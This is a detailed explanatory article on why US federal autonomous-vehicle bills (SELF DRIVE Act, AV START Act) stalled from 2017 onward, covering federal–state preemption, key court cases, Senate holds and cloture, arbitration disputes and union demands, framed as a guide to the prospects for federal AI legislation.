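# Why federal self-driving car legislation stalled, and what that suggests about federal AI law

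## How the United States divides power over cars, and how a bill gets through the Senate

The United States has no national law written for self-driving cars. Members of Congress have tried to pass one since 2017, with support from the industry and senior figures in both parties, but every attempt has failed. The law firm Steptoe described the Senate's 2017 bill at the time as an agreement between Gary Peters, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and now leads his party in the Senate. When the committee returned to the subject in February 2026, its current chairman, Ted Cruz, complained that Congress "has failed to establish a clear federal framework", according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026). By then, driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers in several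 American cities.

In 2025 and 2026 Congress fought over a national law for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. As with self-driving cars, the industry wants a single national rule, and the states have started writing their own. Whether to expect the same result depends on why the car bills failed. The reasons are hard to follow without some background on the 1966 statute that divides authority over cars between Washington and the states, and on the Senate procedures that let a minority of senators, or sometimes one senator, stop a bill.

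A self-driving vehicle is one with an *automated driving system*, which is hardware and software that does all of the driving in at least some conditions. Engineers usually grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5, on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. Level 2 systems steer and brake together while a human supervises, so a car with only Level 2 is not self-driving, even if it is marketed that way. A Level 3 system drives in limited conditions and returns control to a human when those conditions end. Level 4 may need no human within its operating area, and Level 5, which would work everywhere, is not yet on the market. A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Bills usually define such companies by the computing power they use in training, their revenue, or both.

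### Who regulates what

In September 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which put the design and performance of vehicles under federal control. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, exercises that control today. It issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, binding rules on particular parts and functions such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. There are dozens of these standards, but they cover only some of what a car does.

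A manufacturer certifies that a new model meets the standards and then sells it, without NHTSA inspecting or approving it first. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Congress's automated driving bills are both more and less than they seem*, contrasts this with Europe, where regulators approve vehicles in advance. NHTSA does most of its enforcement after vehicles go on sale. It can open an investigation, which generally takes between 4 and 18 months, and if it finds a safety defect, it can require a recall, in which the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the remedy. Smith points out that this power extends to vehicles that comply with every standard, because the Act defines safety broadly, as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury. NHTSA has used this power on automated vehicles for problems including software errors and braking, and manufacturers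 have sometimes fixed the problem by sending new software to the cars.

So self-driving cars remained legal and subject to federal law after the bills failed. A developer can fit its system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, certify the car and put it on the road without asking NHTSA for anything. Smith argues that a company could even run a fleet of its own vehicles inside one state without certifying them, because the Act's ban on uncertified vehicles, on its plain meaning, applies only to sale and interstate commerce. That is one lawyer's reading, but any developer could use certified ordinary cars, and this removed much of the urgency that might otherwise have pushed a bill through.

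States license drivers, write and enforce traffic laws, inspect vehicles, and set the rules on insurance and liability. They have extended these powers to self-driving vehicles. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted some legislation on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Tenley Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a research note for the Connecticut legislature, counted 38 states whose laws specifically address liability coverage for testing or operating these vehicles.

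This division works as long as the driver and the vehicle are separate. A state tests whether a person can obey a red light before licensing her, and it takes the license away if she keeps running red lights. When software does the driving, the driver is a component that the manufacturer installed. A state test of that component resembles both a driving test, which is the state's business, and a rule about vehicle performance, which is the federal government's. There is no obvious way to decide which description is right, and Congress had no reason to provide one in the 1966 Act.

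NHTSA wrote many of its federal standards for a car with a person at the wheel, so a Level 4 vehicle that doesn't use pedals may still need them to comply. Most Level 4 vehicles on the road have kept their manual controls for this reason. A company that wants to remove the controls needs either a new standard or an exemption, which is NHTSA's permission to put a limited number of noncomplying vehicles on the road.

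An earlier Congressional Research Service briefing, *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, listed the policy disagreements that had kept Congress from legislating. They included how far to change the traditional split between federal and state authority now that the roles of driver and vehicle are merging, how many exemptions to allow, and how detailed cybersecurity rules should be.

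### When federal law displaces state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Federal law can set a *floor*, a minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does.

The preemption clause for car safety standards is in section 30103(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Relationship to other laws*. When a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if it "is identical to the standard prescribed under this chapter". A state that thinks the federal brake standard is too weak cannot enact a tougher one for the cars its residents buy, but it may require better brakes on the vehicles it buys for its own use.

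Preemption under subsection (b) begins only when a federal standard exists, and that condition matters at least as much. NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated driving system must drive. It asked for public comment on a framework for one in 2020, and in March 2026 it was still analyzing the comments. Until it sets a standard, states can write their own rules on the software's competence without having to match a federal one, which is the worst part of the present arrangement for the companies. The 2017 bills would have changed the clause, and Steptoe expected the scope of that change to be contentious.

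Subsection (e), the savings clause, preserves some state law despite preemption. Under it, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Common law, which judges develop case by case, includes most of the rules under which an injured person sues a manufacturer for negligence or a defective design. A carmaker can therefore follow every federal rule and still lose such a suit.

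The Supreme Court has held that subsection (e) does not protect every such lawsuit, although it seems to when read alone. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver who had crashed in a car without airbags sued Honda for leaving them out. The federal standard at the time required carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", devices that protect people without any action on their part, starting with 10% of new cars. Manufacturers could choose between airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices.

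The Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) retraces the reasoning in *Geier*. The justices agreed that the preemption clause did not bar the suit, mainly because the savings clause showed that Congress meant such suits to continue. But they found that, even with the savings clause, state law, including a jury's verdict, gives way when it stands as an obstacle to the purposes of a federal rule. Honda won because the suit conflicted with the Department of Transportation's plan to have a mix of devices on the road. Department officials remembered the public's anger at an earlier device that froze the ignition until the occupant buckled up. They worried that airbags might injure children sitting out of position, and that owners would not pay to replace them. They also hoped to learn from the mix which devices worked best. If juries could punish a company for not choosing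 airbags, manufacturers would all choose airbags and there would be no mix.

*Williamson* looked very similar. In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Two members of her family, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The federal standard had let Mazda choose either kind of belt for that seat, and the California courts followed *Geier* and dismissed the family's suit. The Supreme Court reversed them without dissent because the regulators had left the choice open for a different reason. They believed the lap-and-shoulder belt was safer, but declined to require it mostly because it cost more than they thought worthwhile. Unlike the regulators in *Geier*, they had not feared a backlash or wanted variety. The Court held that a judgment about cost did not stop a jury from reaching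 a different view. Almost every safety rule involves such a judgment, and treating each rule as a maximum would leave the savings clause with little effect.

Even where a federal car standard bars states from requiring more, people can thus normally still sue a manufacturer for doing only what the standard requires. The standard blocks such lawsuits when federal regulators gave manufacturers a choice in order to serve an important goal. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately in *Williamson* to stress that a standard doesn't block lawsuits merely because it gives manufacturers options.

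The results of this test have been hard to predict. Duke University's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (2021), a digest of the case law, includes several disputes over one federal standard for window glass. The Texas Supreme Court treated the standard as a minimum and allowed a claim about a bus without laminated windows. The highest courts of West Virginia and South Carolina held that the same standard blocked claims about tempered glass, and the South Carolina court did so even after the U.S. Supreme Court had decided *Williamson* and sent the case back for reconsideration. The Texas case also involved missing passenger seat belts, which no federal rule addressed for that kind of bus, and the court held that the lack of a rule did not block the claim. A court that took the same view of automated driving would let an injured pedestrian sue over the software's driving, at least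 until NHTSA writes a standard for it. Trial lawyers and manufacturers therefore both care a great deal about the wording of a savings clause.

### How the Senate passes a bill, or does not

A bill needs a majority in both the House and the Senate before it goes to the president. In the House, the majority party can usually bring a bill to a vote when enough members support it. In the Senate, debate on most matters has no fixed end, so a senator who opposes a bill can prolong debate to prevent a vote, a tactic called the filibuster.

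The quick way around it is *unanimous consent*. The majority leader asks whether anyone objects to passing the bill, and if nobody does, it passes in moments. Many uncontroversial bills become law this way. One objection defeats the request, and a senator who plans to object can tell the leadership in advance, which is known as a *hold*. The leadership can still proceed without that senator's agreement, but holds are effective because doing so takes time.

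The Senate's formal method for ending debate is *cloture*. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session after that, and the motion needs three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. If it passes, up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, most bills are open to at least two filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. A leader may have to go through cloture twice, with up to 60 hours of debate after cloture, even if 90 senators support the bill and only one is determined to block it. Leaders rarely give a car bill that much time, so a small group can kill one that would easily win a vote.

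When more senators oppose a bill, any 41 of them can defeat cloture, the motion to end debate, which needs 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in the Congress that began in 2025, so on a party-line question they needed seven votes from the other side. Opponents no longer have to stand and talk for hours, and since the 1970s the threat of a filibuster has usually been enough, as Bloomberg's *What’s the ‘Nuclear Option’ to Kill the Filibuster?* (2025) explains. Once debate ends, a simple majority can pass the bill. Legislative Procedure's *Republicans Don’t Need Cloture to Overcome SAVE America Act Filibuster* objects to treating the two votes as the same, but notes that majorities rely on cloture because it is predictable. In practice, sponsors therefore try to find 60 votes.

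The Senate has ways around the threshold. Budget reconciliation bills pass by simple majority, but Senate rules largely confine them to taxes and spending. The more common route is to attach a measure as a rider to a *must-pass bill*, one that Congress is almost certain to enact, such as an annual spending or defense bill. A senator who dislikes the rider then has to decide whether to hold up the whole bill. Congress has passed self-driving measures this way before. The highway acts of 2015 and 2021 set up grant programs that could pay for automated-vehicle projects, and the 2015 act also required a review of federal policy. In documents accompanying the spending acts for 2023 and 2024, Congress directed NHTSA to report regularly on its work. None of these measures addressed the preemption clause. A contested rider still needs the agreement of the committee leaders who negotiate the larger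 bill, and they have good reason to drop anything that endangers it.

A bill also dies if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Its sponsors must then reintroduce it, and the committees that consider it may have new chairs and priorities. The current Congress ends at the start of January 2027, and Political Wire's *John Thune Vows to Maximize Lame Duck Push* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans plan extra days and votes before Democrats take control of the chamber.

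The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule, not part of the Constitution, and it may not last. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) described President Trump pressing Senate Republicans in the summer of 2026 to abolish the legislative filibuster so they could pass a voter ID bill. Some senators responded by putting their positions in writing. Becker's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026), published on the conservative site RedState, reported that after the November elections Thune was pleading with Democrats to preserve the rule. If Democrats abolish it, a party with 51 votes could pass a car bill or an AI bill alone, and the failures since 2017 would be a much weaker guide to what happens next.

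## The 2017 and 2018 bills that nearly passed

The first attempt came closest to becoming law. In September 2017 the House passed a self-driving car bill without opposition, and a month later a Senate committee approved its own version, also without opposition. Republicans controlled both chambers, and carmakers, technology companies and several senior Democrats supported the legislation. The full Senate never voted on either bill, and by December 2018 the sponsors had given up.

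### The House bill

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, negotiated the House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388). Their committee, Energy and Commerce, approved it 54 to 0 in July 2017. On September 6, Latta brought it to the floor under suspension of the rules, a procedure for widely supported bills that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires approval by two-thirds of those voting. The House passed it by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

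The debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), was friendly. Schakowsky still wanted more work on how federal, state and local governments should share responsibility, and on "protecting access to courts when necessary". Senators spent much of 2018 arguing about both issues.

One of the industry's two main gains would have been the ability to deploy more vehicles without steering wheels and pedals. An exemption from the safety standards covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and the House bill would have raised the limit to 25,000 per manufacturer in the first year and 100,000 by the third. A company would still have had to show NHTSA that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. Some critics thought limits this high would let manufacturers do whatever they wanted. Smith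 pointed out that NHTSA had more control over exempt vehicles than over certified ones, because a company had to persuade the agency before it could get an exemption.

The other gain was protection from state rules, even where NHTSA had set no standard. The House bill barred any state law on the "design, construction, or performance" of self-driving vehicles unless it was identical to a federal standard. Because there was no federal standard on automated driving, states would have had no say over these subjects. They would have kept authority over registration, licensing, insurance, traffic and several other subjects, except where a state's law was an "unreasonable restriction" on the vehicle's design or performance, and nobody could know in advance how a judge would interpret that phrase. State groups, including the National Governors Association, put out two letters as the bill moved through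 the House, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017), a notice from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The bill also provided that its preemption section would not displace common law claims.

In exchange, developers would have had to send NHTSA a certification explaining how they were addressing safety, with test results. The Department of Transportation would have had two years to write the rule requiring these certifications. It would also have had to publish a plan for new safety standards within a year and start work on the first one within 18 months. The bill set no date for finishing a standard, and it barred the department from delaying testing or sales until it had reviewed a company's certification.

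### What the Senate committee changed

John Thune and Gary Peters introduced the AV START Act (S. 1885) in the Senate on September 28, 2017, with one other senator from each party. Its preemption section matched the one in the House bill. The Commerce Committee took up the bill six days later. Members had filed more than 64 amendments, and the committee adopted 26 of them together by voice vote, according to *Senate Commerce Advances Automated Vehicle Bill, "AV START"* (2017) from the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank.

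One of the 26 amendments, from Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cut the exemption caps. The printed bill, the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017), shows both the original and amended figures.

| Vehicles a manufacturer could exempt | House bill | Senate bill as introduced | Senate bill after committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Year 2 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
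| Year 3 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Year 4 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

After four years a manufacturer could ask for more than 80,000.

Bill Nelson of Florida, the committee's senior Democrat, rewrote the preemption section. His version barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles on the nine subjects that manufacturers would have to cover in a *safety evaluation report* to NHTSA. These included cybersecurity, crash protection, what the vehicle does after a crash, and how well it detects and responds to objects. When a federal standard on one of the subjects took effect, the special ban on that subject would end, and the ordinary rule of the 1966 Act would require state standards to match the federal one. Eno's account of the amendment says only that state laws would no longer be preempted at that point, and omits the requirement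 to match the federal standard.

The nine subjects covered most of what the software does, so the ban was not much narrower than the House's. The rewrite also dropped the list of things that stayed with the states, such as licensing, insurance and traffic, and that mattered later. One of the nine subjects was how a vehicle takes account of traffic laws, so without the list, a company could argue that the bill barred states from setting traffic rules for driverless cars.

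The rewrite also changed the clause on lawsuits. As introduced, the bill used the House's plain sentence protecting common law claims. The new sentence also protected claims for damages under state statutes, but it began with the words "Subject to subsection (b)(3)(A)", the preemption paragraph. A manufacturer could have argued that a jury's verdict against its software amounted to a state rule on performance, so the preemption paragraph overrode the protection. A court might well have rejected this argument, but trial lawyers had reason to worry because Honda had won *Geier* despite a savings clause that seemed to protect common law claims.

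Like the House certification, the Senate bill's safety evaluation report would have given NHTSA information but no veto. The Senate requirement would have started sooner, within 90 days of enactment (Eno Center for Transportation, *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills*, 2017).

Both bills left out heavy trucks. The House bill excluded commercial vehicles, and the Senate bill covered nothing above 10,000 pounds. Labor groups worried about drivers' jobs had asked for this, and unions would fight over trucks again in later Congresses. Thune had held a hearing to build support for including trucks, and Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, offered an amendment to include them but withdrew it because he didn't have the votes. Smith notes that truck makers could still apply for the ordinary exemption of 2,500 vehicles a year, so they lost less than the dispute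 suggests.

Blumenthal also proposed that every self-driving car have a person behind the wheel who could take over. Thune and Nelson objected that this would defeat the purpose of the bill, and Blumenthal withdrew it.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on October 4, according to its *Senate Commerce Approves AV START Act, Other bills and nominations*. Supporters often described the vote as unanimous, though it is safer to say only that nobody insisted on a recorded vote. Blumenthal, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Tom Udall of New Mexico had put amendments into the package, but five months later all three signed a letter against the bill as it stood.

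### Holds, letters and the crash in Tempe

The bill's trouble in the Senate became public on February 12, 2018, when McKinnon (2018), in *Self-Driving Car Safety Legislation Stalls in The Senate*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that at least three Democrats had placed holds on it. They were Blumenthal, Markey and Dianne Feinstein of California. Blumenthal said the bill did too little to protect drivers, passengers and pedestrians. Markey's concerns were mostly about cyberattacks and privacy. Feinstein's office would not comment, but people who knew her views described them as the most far-reaching of the three. Consumer groups believed the bill would cancel California's requirement for a backup driver in test vehicles. A lawyer for General Motors said that a few holds were to be expected and that the Senate supported the bill by a wide margin.

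The public dispute over forced arbitration began a few weeks later. A forced arbitration clause is a contract term that sends a customer's future claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. On March 2, consumer advocates Levine, Nader, Gillis and colleagues (2018) asked the committee's leaders, in *Lack of consumer protection in AV START from forced arbitration clauses*, to ban such clauses for self-driving vehicles. They argued that a buyer who has signed an arbitration clause can't use the right to sue that a savings clause preserves. They also objected that arbitration has no jury, almost no appeal and little access to the other side's evidence, and that arbitrators depend on repeat business from companies. In 2002 Congress had protected car dealers from arbitration clauses in manufacturers' franchise contracts, and the advocates wanted the same protection for car buyers. Ed Walters,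 who teaches robotics law at Georgetown, told CNN (2018) that if a defect injures someone and the case ends in a confidential proceeding, other owners may not learn of the defect until it hurts them too.

On March 14 five Democratic senators, Udall, Feinstein, Blumenthal, Markey and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, wrote to Thune and Peters. The Office of Senator Tom Udall (2018) published the full letter. It is polite, and it accepts that a temporary framework made sense until the technology was ready for federal standards. The main complaint was that the bill "indefinitely preempts" state safety rules, even if NHTSA never produced a standard to replace them. The senators proposed an expiry date for the preemption, which would give everyone a reason to get the standards written. They also asked for:

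- exemptions that were temporary and open to review, with caps that applied to a whole company and not to each model;
- a clear statement that the bill would not interfere with state traffic laws;
- safeguards on cybersecurity and privacy;
- safety reports for partly automated cars, in which a human still has to supervise.

They did not mention arbitration or lawsuits.

Four days later, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Tempe police later called the crash "entirely avoidable" and alleged that the car's safety driver may have been watching Hulu, according to Morning Consult's *Self-Driving Legislation Sputters in 2018, and 2019 Prospects Aren’t Much Better* (2018).

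The next day, safety groups asked senators to delay the bill until federal investigators had finished their work on the Tempe crash and an earlier Tesla crash (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration of AV START*, 2018). That Thursday, ten Democratic senators wrote to 60 developers, including Uber, about forced arbitration, and CNN reported the letter alongside the crash. *Ten Senators Seek Information From Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, lists the signatories. Blumenthal, Markey and Gillibrand signed both letters, but Feinstein did not sign the one about arbitration.

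The holds and both sets of demands came before the crash, so it did not cause the opposition. It was also a poor example of the arbitration problem, because a pedestrian normally has no agreement with the company whose car hits her. But it made delay easier to defend. Before the crash, supporters could say that every month without a bill meant more deaths, and that the danger from the cars was hypothetical. In December, Senate staff were still trying to settle safety questions that dated from that spring's crashes.

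### No time on the floor

Thune had said in February that he would get the bill through even if it took a debate on the Senate floor, but that debate never happened. Any senator with a hold could force the leadership to go through cloture, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) explains why the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, would not do that for this bill. Most nominations were taking 30 hours of debate each. Outside a short list of bills that had to pass, he brought up only those for which senators had unanimously agreed in advance to limit the time, which they never did for this bill.

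The sponsors therefore looked for a must-pass bill to attach theirs to. In July Thune considered using the bill to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, which was due to expire at the end of September. Roll Call's *Thune Adding TSA, NTSB Bills to FAA Authorization* (2018) reports that its managers were trying to cut about 100 amendments to a list short enough for "a couple of days" of debate. A disputed car bill would have made this harder. Feinstein told the Los Angeles Times, in *Driverless-car makers want Congress to free them from state safety standards* (2018), that she would keep opposing the car bill until the sponsors fixed preemption and safety. On September 18 news came that Thune had decided against attaching it, according to an update in Transportation for America's *Fundamentally flawed bill to govern automated vehicles springs back to life* (2018). The sponsors'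 remaining option was the year-end spending bill.

### The December draft

On December 3, 2018, committee staff released a new version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2018). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018) compares it line by line with the committee's bill. The most important changes were in section 3, which covers state law and lawsuits.

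The committee's bill did not mention arbitration. The draft would have made arbitration clauses unenforceable in claims for damages when an automated driving system was involved in a death, or in an injury for which the person sought or received medical treatment. The ban covered companies that made the driving system or controlled how it drove, but not companies that only dispatched, rented, sold or repaired the vehicles. A passenger hurt in a car that one company built and another dispatched might have been able to sue the first in court and still have had to go to arbitration against the second. The ban also did not cover buyers of defective cars that had hurt nobody, although the consumer advocates had emphasized such cases in March.

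It was also temporary. When a federal safety standard took effect for some part of the vehicle's performance, companies could enforce their arbitration clauses again for later claims about that part. Eno saw this as a reason for manufacturers to want federal standards soon. Trial lawyers would lose part of the limit on arbitration with each new standard.

The draft removed the words "Subject to subsection (b)(3)(A)", and nothing in its new preemption paragraph would have exempted anyone from common law liability. Liability under other state laws would also have survived, unless the law "directly or specifically" regulated the design, construction or performance of a self-driving vehicle. These changes undid most of the damage from the 2017 rewrite. An injured person could have sued over bad software without first having to win an argument about whether her lawsuit was a form of state regulation.

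**Traffic rules.** The committee's bill left "design, construction, or performance" undefined. The draft said the phrase did not include compliance with a state's traffic laws or its rules on operating motor vehicles. Under the draft, a city could clearly still ticket a driverless car for running a red light. The effect on California's requirement for a backup driver is less clear. The state could have called it a rule about operating a vehicle, while a manufacturer could have called it a rule about how the vehicle must perform. The 1966 Act never solved this problem, which arises because the driver is part of the car.

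Elsewhere the staff gave the five senators much of what they had asked for in March. The exemption caps would apply to each manufacturer. The draft limited exemptions for self-driving vehicles to five years, with a yearly review, whereas the committee's bill had removed the time limit. Makers of partly automated cars would have to publish safety reports. The staff's list of changes, *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018), also includes a "vision test", which cycling and pedestrian groups had called for. This was much weaker than the test a human driver takes. The manufacturer would have run the test itself and described the result in its safety report, and NHTSA still could not have kept a car off the road based on that report.

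The draft did not give the ban on state rules the expiry date the senators wanted. It required the Department of Transportation to begin writing standards on the subjects of the safety reports, but the ban would have lasted until those standards took effect, however long that took. According to Roll Call's *Driverless Industry Surges Forward While Hill Hiccups on Regulation* (2018), Feinstein still wanted "a firm timetable" for the federal standards and stronger protection for state and local traffic safety laws.

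### Support on Monday, opposition by Friday

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, had negotiated with the committee for months. Thune said its support was a "big part of the equation" in getting Democrats to agree. On the day the draft came out, the association said it could support the arbitration and preemption language in section 3, but by Friday it opposed the bill. Courtney obtained the association's message to lawmakers and reported on it in the Bloomberg Government article *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*.

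The association's two positions were consistent. On Monday it endorsed the one section of the bill it had negotiated and warned that parts it had not been able to review might have problems. On Friday it still supported that section, though it noted that the arbitration language helped only people injured by a self-driving vehicle and relatives of people killed by one. But after reading the whole draft, it believed that "several of the new sections" would harm consumers, passengers and other road users.

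It did not identify those sections in the passages that Courtney quotes. The five sections before the draft's closing one were all new, and covered safety reports for partly automated cars, the effects of self-driving vehicles on safety, cybersecurity tools, privacy in passenger cars, and headlamps. Perhaps something in one of these worried the lawyers. Courtney also reports that Friday's message followed several days of criticism from Democrats and groups allied with them. Consumer advocates had raised the arbitration issue in public, and an association that accepted a concession for itself and then helped pass a bill its allies hated would have suffered for it afterwards. Both explanations fit the facts, and both may be true.

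By then Thune was calling the bill a long shot. "Every time we whack a mole, another one pops up," he told Roll Call. Schakowsky, who had helped write the House bill, said that the draft fell "woefully short" and that the Senate had not consulted the House about it. Eno reasoned that the bill could still pass as part of the year-end spending package, despite the objections of Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey, if the package had 60 votes without them and the leaders of both chambers wanted the bill included. But the package never came. The Senate passed a short extension of existing funding with no car provisions, and Congress then deadlocked over President Trump's demand for border wall money. On December 19, Thune said, "You can put a nail in that coffin" (Dodge, 2018, *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*).

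### Who killed it

Supporters blamed the trial lawyers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* that the lawyers turned to the car bill to make up for losing *Epic Systems*, a Supreme Court case on arbitration, in May 2018. It said the bill stalled because Democrats needed the association's money for the midterm elections.

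The dates don't fit this explanation. On March 2, consumer advocates asked for an arbitration ban, and ten senators took up the issue three weeks later, both well before the Court ruled. The bill had already stalled by then, because three senators had placed holds on it by mid-February, and none of the reported reasons for those holds was arbitration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's own earlier paper, *Debunking the Dilatory Objections to the AV START Act*, blamed the five senators who wrote to Thune in March. If the lawyers cared only about arbitration, it is also odd that they turned against the bill in the week they largely got what they wanted on the issue.

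There is better evidence for a weaker version of the charge. Thune had no reason to exaggerate the association's importance while he was still courting it, and he thought its approval would bring most Democrats along. In the Detroit News article *Self-Driving Bill Hits Dead End In U.S. Senate*, Laing (2018) called the association's opposition a central roadblock. Eno, which was not campaigning for either side, blamed the delay on the trial lawyers first and other interests second. The lawyers probably did decide whether the bill could have broad Democratic support in December, but it is much less likely that they could have won over Feinstein. She had not signed the arbitration letter, and she was still objecting to the parts about state law after the draft had met most of the lawyers' demands. One determined senator could make the bill require more floor time than McConnell would give it.

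Opponents said the bill removed state protections before any federal protections existed to replace them. That describes the text accurately, except that NHTSA would have kept its power to investigate and order recalls. It also fits the order of events better, since preemption was the main complaint in the March letter and was still Feinstein's complaint in December. But it doesn't explain why Markey's hold was mostly about hacking and privacy, or why House Democrats had let through a bill with the same gap. And the Tempe crash happened when states had all the authority the opponents wanted to preserve, in a state that had welcomed the companies.

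Even the participants' summaries differ on which objections went unresolved. Dodge lists privacy, safety and preemption, while a 2019 article on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, lists cybersecurity, privacy and arbitration.

Peters gave Laing a simpler explanation. He said the House had passed its bill so easily that people who had paid no attention realized it might become law, and they brought their concerns to the Senate. The dates fit this well, since nearly all the organized opposition appeared between February and December 2018, after the votes that made the bill look certain to pass. Each group had its own objection, and settling one did not satisfy the others.

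The senators' worry about timing seems more justified now than it did then, because NHTSA still has no standard for automated driving. The 2018 draft would have required the department to begin writing standards, which might have sped up the process. If it hadn't, the ban on state rules would by now have been in force for more than seven years without a federal standard.

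## Attempts to revive the bill from 2019 to 2024

In the summer of 2019, Thune said he would reintroduce the bill the Senate committee had approved and negotiate from there (Lent and Sharma, 2019, *Key Congressional Committees Appear to Revive Focus on Autonomous Vehicles Legislation*). But Democrats had won the House in 2018, so Frank Pallone of New Jersey now chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Schakowsky ran the subcommittee that handled cars. Supporters made three serious attempts over the next five years, and none cleared a committee.

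### The easy sections first

House and Senate staff set out to write one bill together, which would at least avoid a repeat of Schakowsky's complaint that the Senate had not consulted the House. They asked for comments and received letters from well over 100 organizations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Moves Forward on Bipartisan Autonomous Vehicle Bill* (2019).

On October 28, 2019, committee staff released three draft sections. One would have let a manufacturer exempt up to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each later year, though the staff marked these numbers as unsettled. NHTSA would have had 180 days to decide on each application. The other two covered testing and an advisory council. Akin Gump's *New Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Proposed* (2019) noted that the committees had not yet released anything on preemption, liability, privacy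 or cybersecurity, the subjects that had blocked the last bill.

A Senate hearing that November took up a new demand from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot write rules. Having just issued its findings on the Uber crash in Tempe, the board wanted the Department of Transportation to make developers submit safety assessments, and to review them before allowing tests on public roads. The 2017 and 2018 bills had all avoided giving the government that power to block tests. Senate Democrats agreed with the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, that the assessments should be compulsory. NHTSA's acting head, James Owens, replied that too many restrictions could stunt a technology still in development.

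Seven more sections followed in February 2020. The National Association of Counties' *Congress nears agreement on comprehensive framework for autonomous vehicles* (2020) lists them: cybersecurity, consumer education, crash data, staffing, funding, the disabling of manual controls, and the exclusion of trucks. Members had not yet agreed on much of the text, which was still in brackets. The counties shared the states' old complaint about preemption and warned of "a safety vacuum where no one can act".

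Rozen reports in *Self-Driving Car Bill Drafts Silent on Maker Accountability* that committee staff said these were the last sections they would send out for comment, but that none of them mentioned forced arbitration. Pallone said at a hearing that week that he would oppose forced arbitration in any new bill. Blumenthal said the next day, "Whenever there is compulsory arbitration, I would oppose it."

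The hearing also exposed a weak point in the industry's case. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, pointed out that companies had sent NHTSA few applications for exemptions, which suggested little demand for a higher limit. Eno Center for Transportation's *House Tees Up Revamp of an Automated Vehicle Bill* also reports the argument of the carmakers' lobbyist, John Bozzella, who wanted bigger fleets because they would produce more safety data. The low number of applications was ambiguous evidence, however, because a company might not bother to design a car without pedals if it could sell only 2,500 a year.

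In April 2020 House Republicans published an article promoting self-driving cars as a help during the COVID-19 pandemic, and five labor organizations wrote to the committee that proceeding with the bill would be "a grave mistake". Their letter, published by the Transportation Trades Department (2020), asked for more hearings after the emergency. The committees never released a complete bill. In September Latta and Greg Walden of Oregon, the senior Republican on Energy and Commerce, reintroduced the SELF DRIVE Act without Democratic support. Honigman wrote in *Federal U.S. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Would Update Safety Compliance & Risks* (2020) that it did not expect the bill to reach the floor.

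### What the unions asked for

The Transportation Trades Department, which had joined in the April letter, is the AFL-CIO's arm for transportation unions. In 2021 it had 33 member unions, including the Transport Workers Union, which represents bus and subway workers in New York and other cities. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, were not members but worked with the department on self-driving vehicles.

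In May 2021, transportation unions set out their shared terms in the Transportation Trades Department's *Labor Principles for Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2021). They wanted Congress to exclude vehicles over 10,000 pounds from any self-driving bill. They also wanted it to require a human operator on board smaller vehicles that carried passengers as a service, "regardless of how far AV technology develops". The bill would have to advance together with a workforce plan that included retraining money, wage supplements and limits on the use of independent contractors. The unions also asked for rules favoring American manufacturing.

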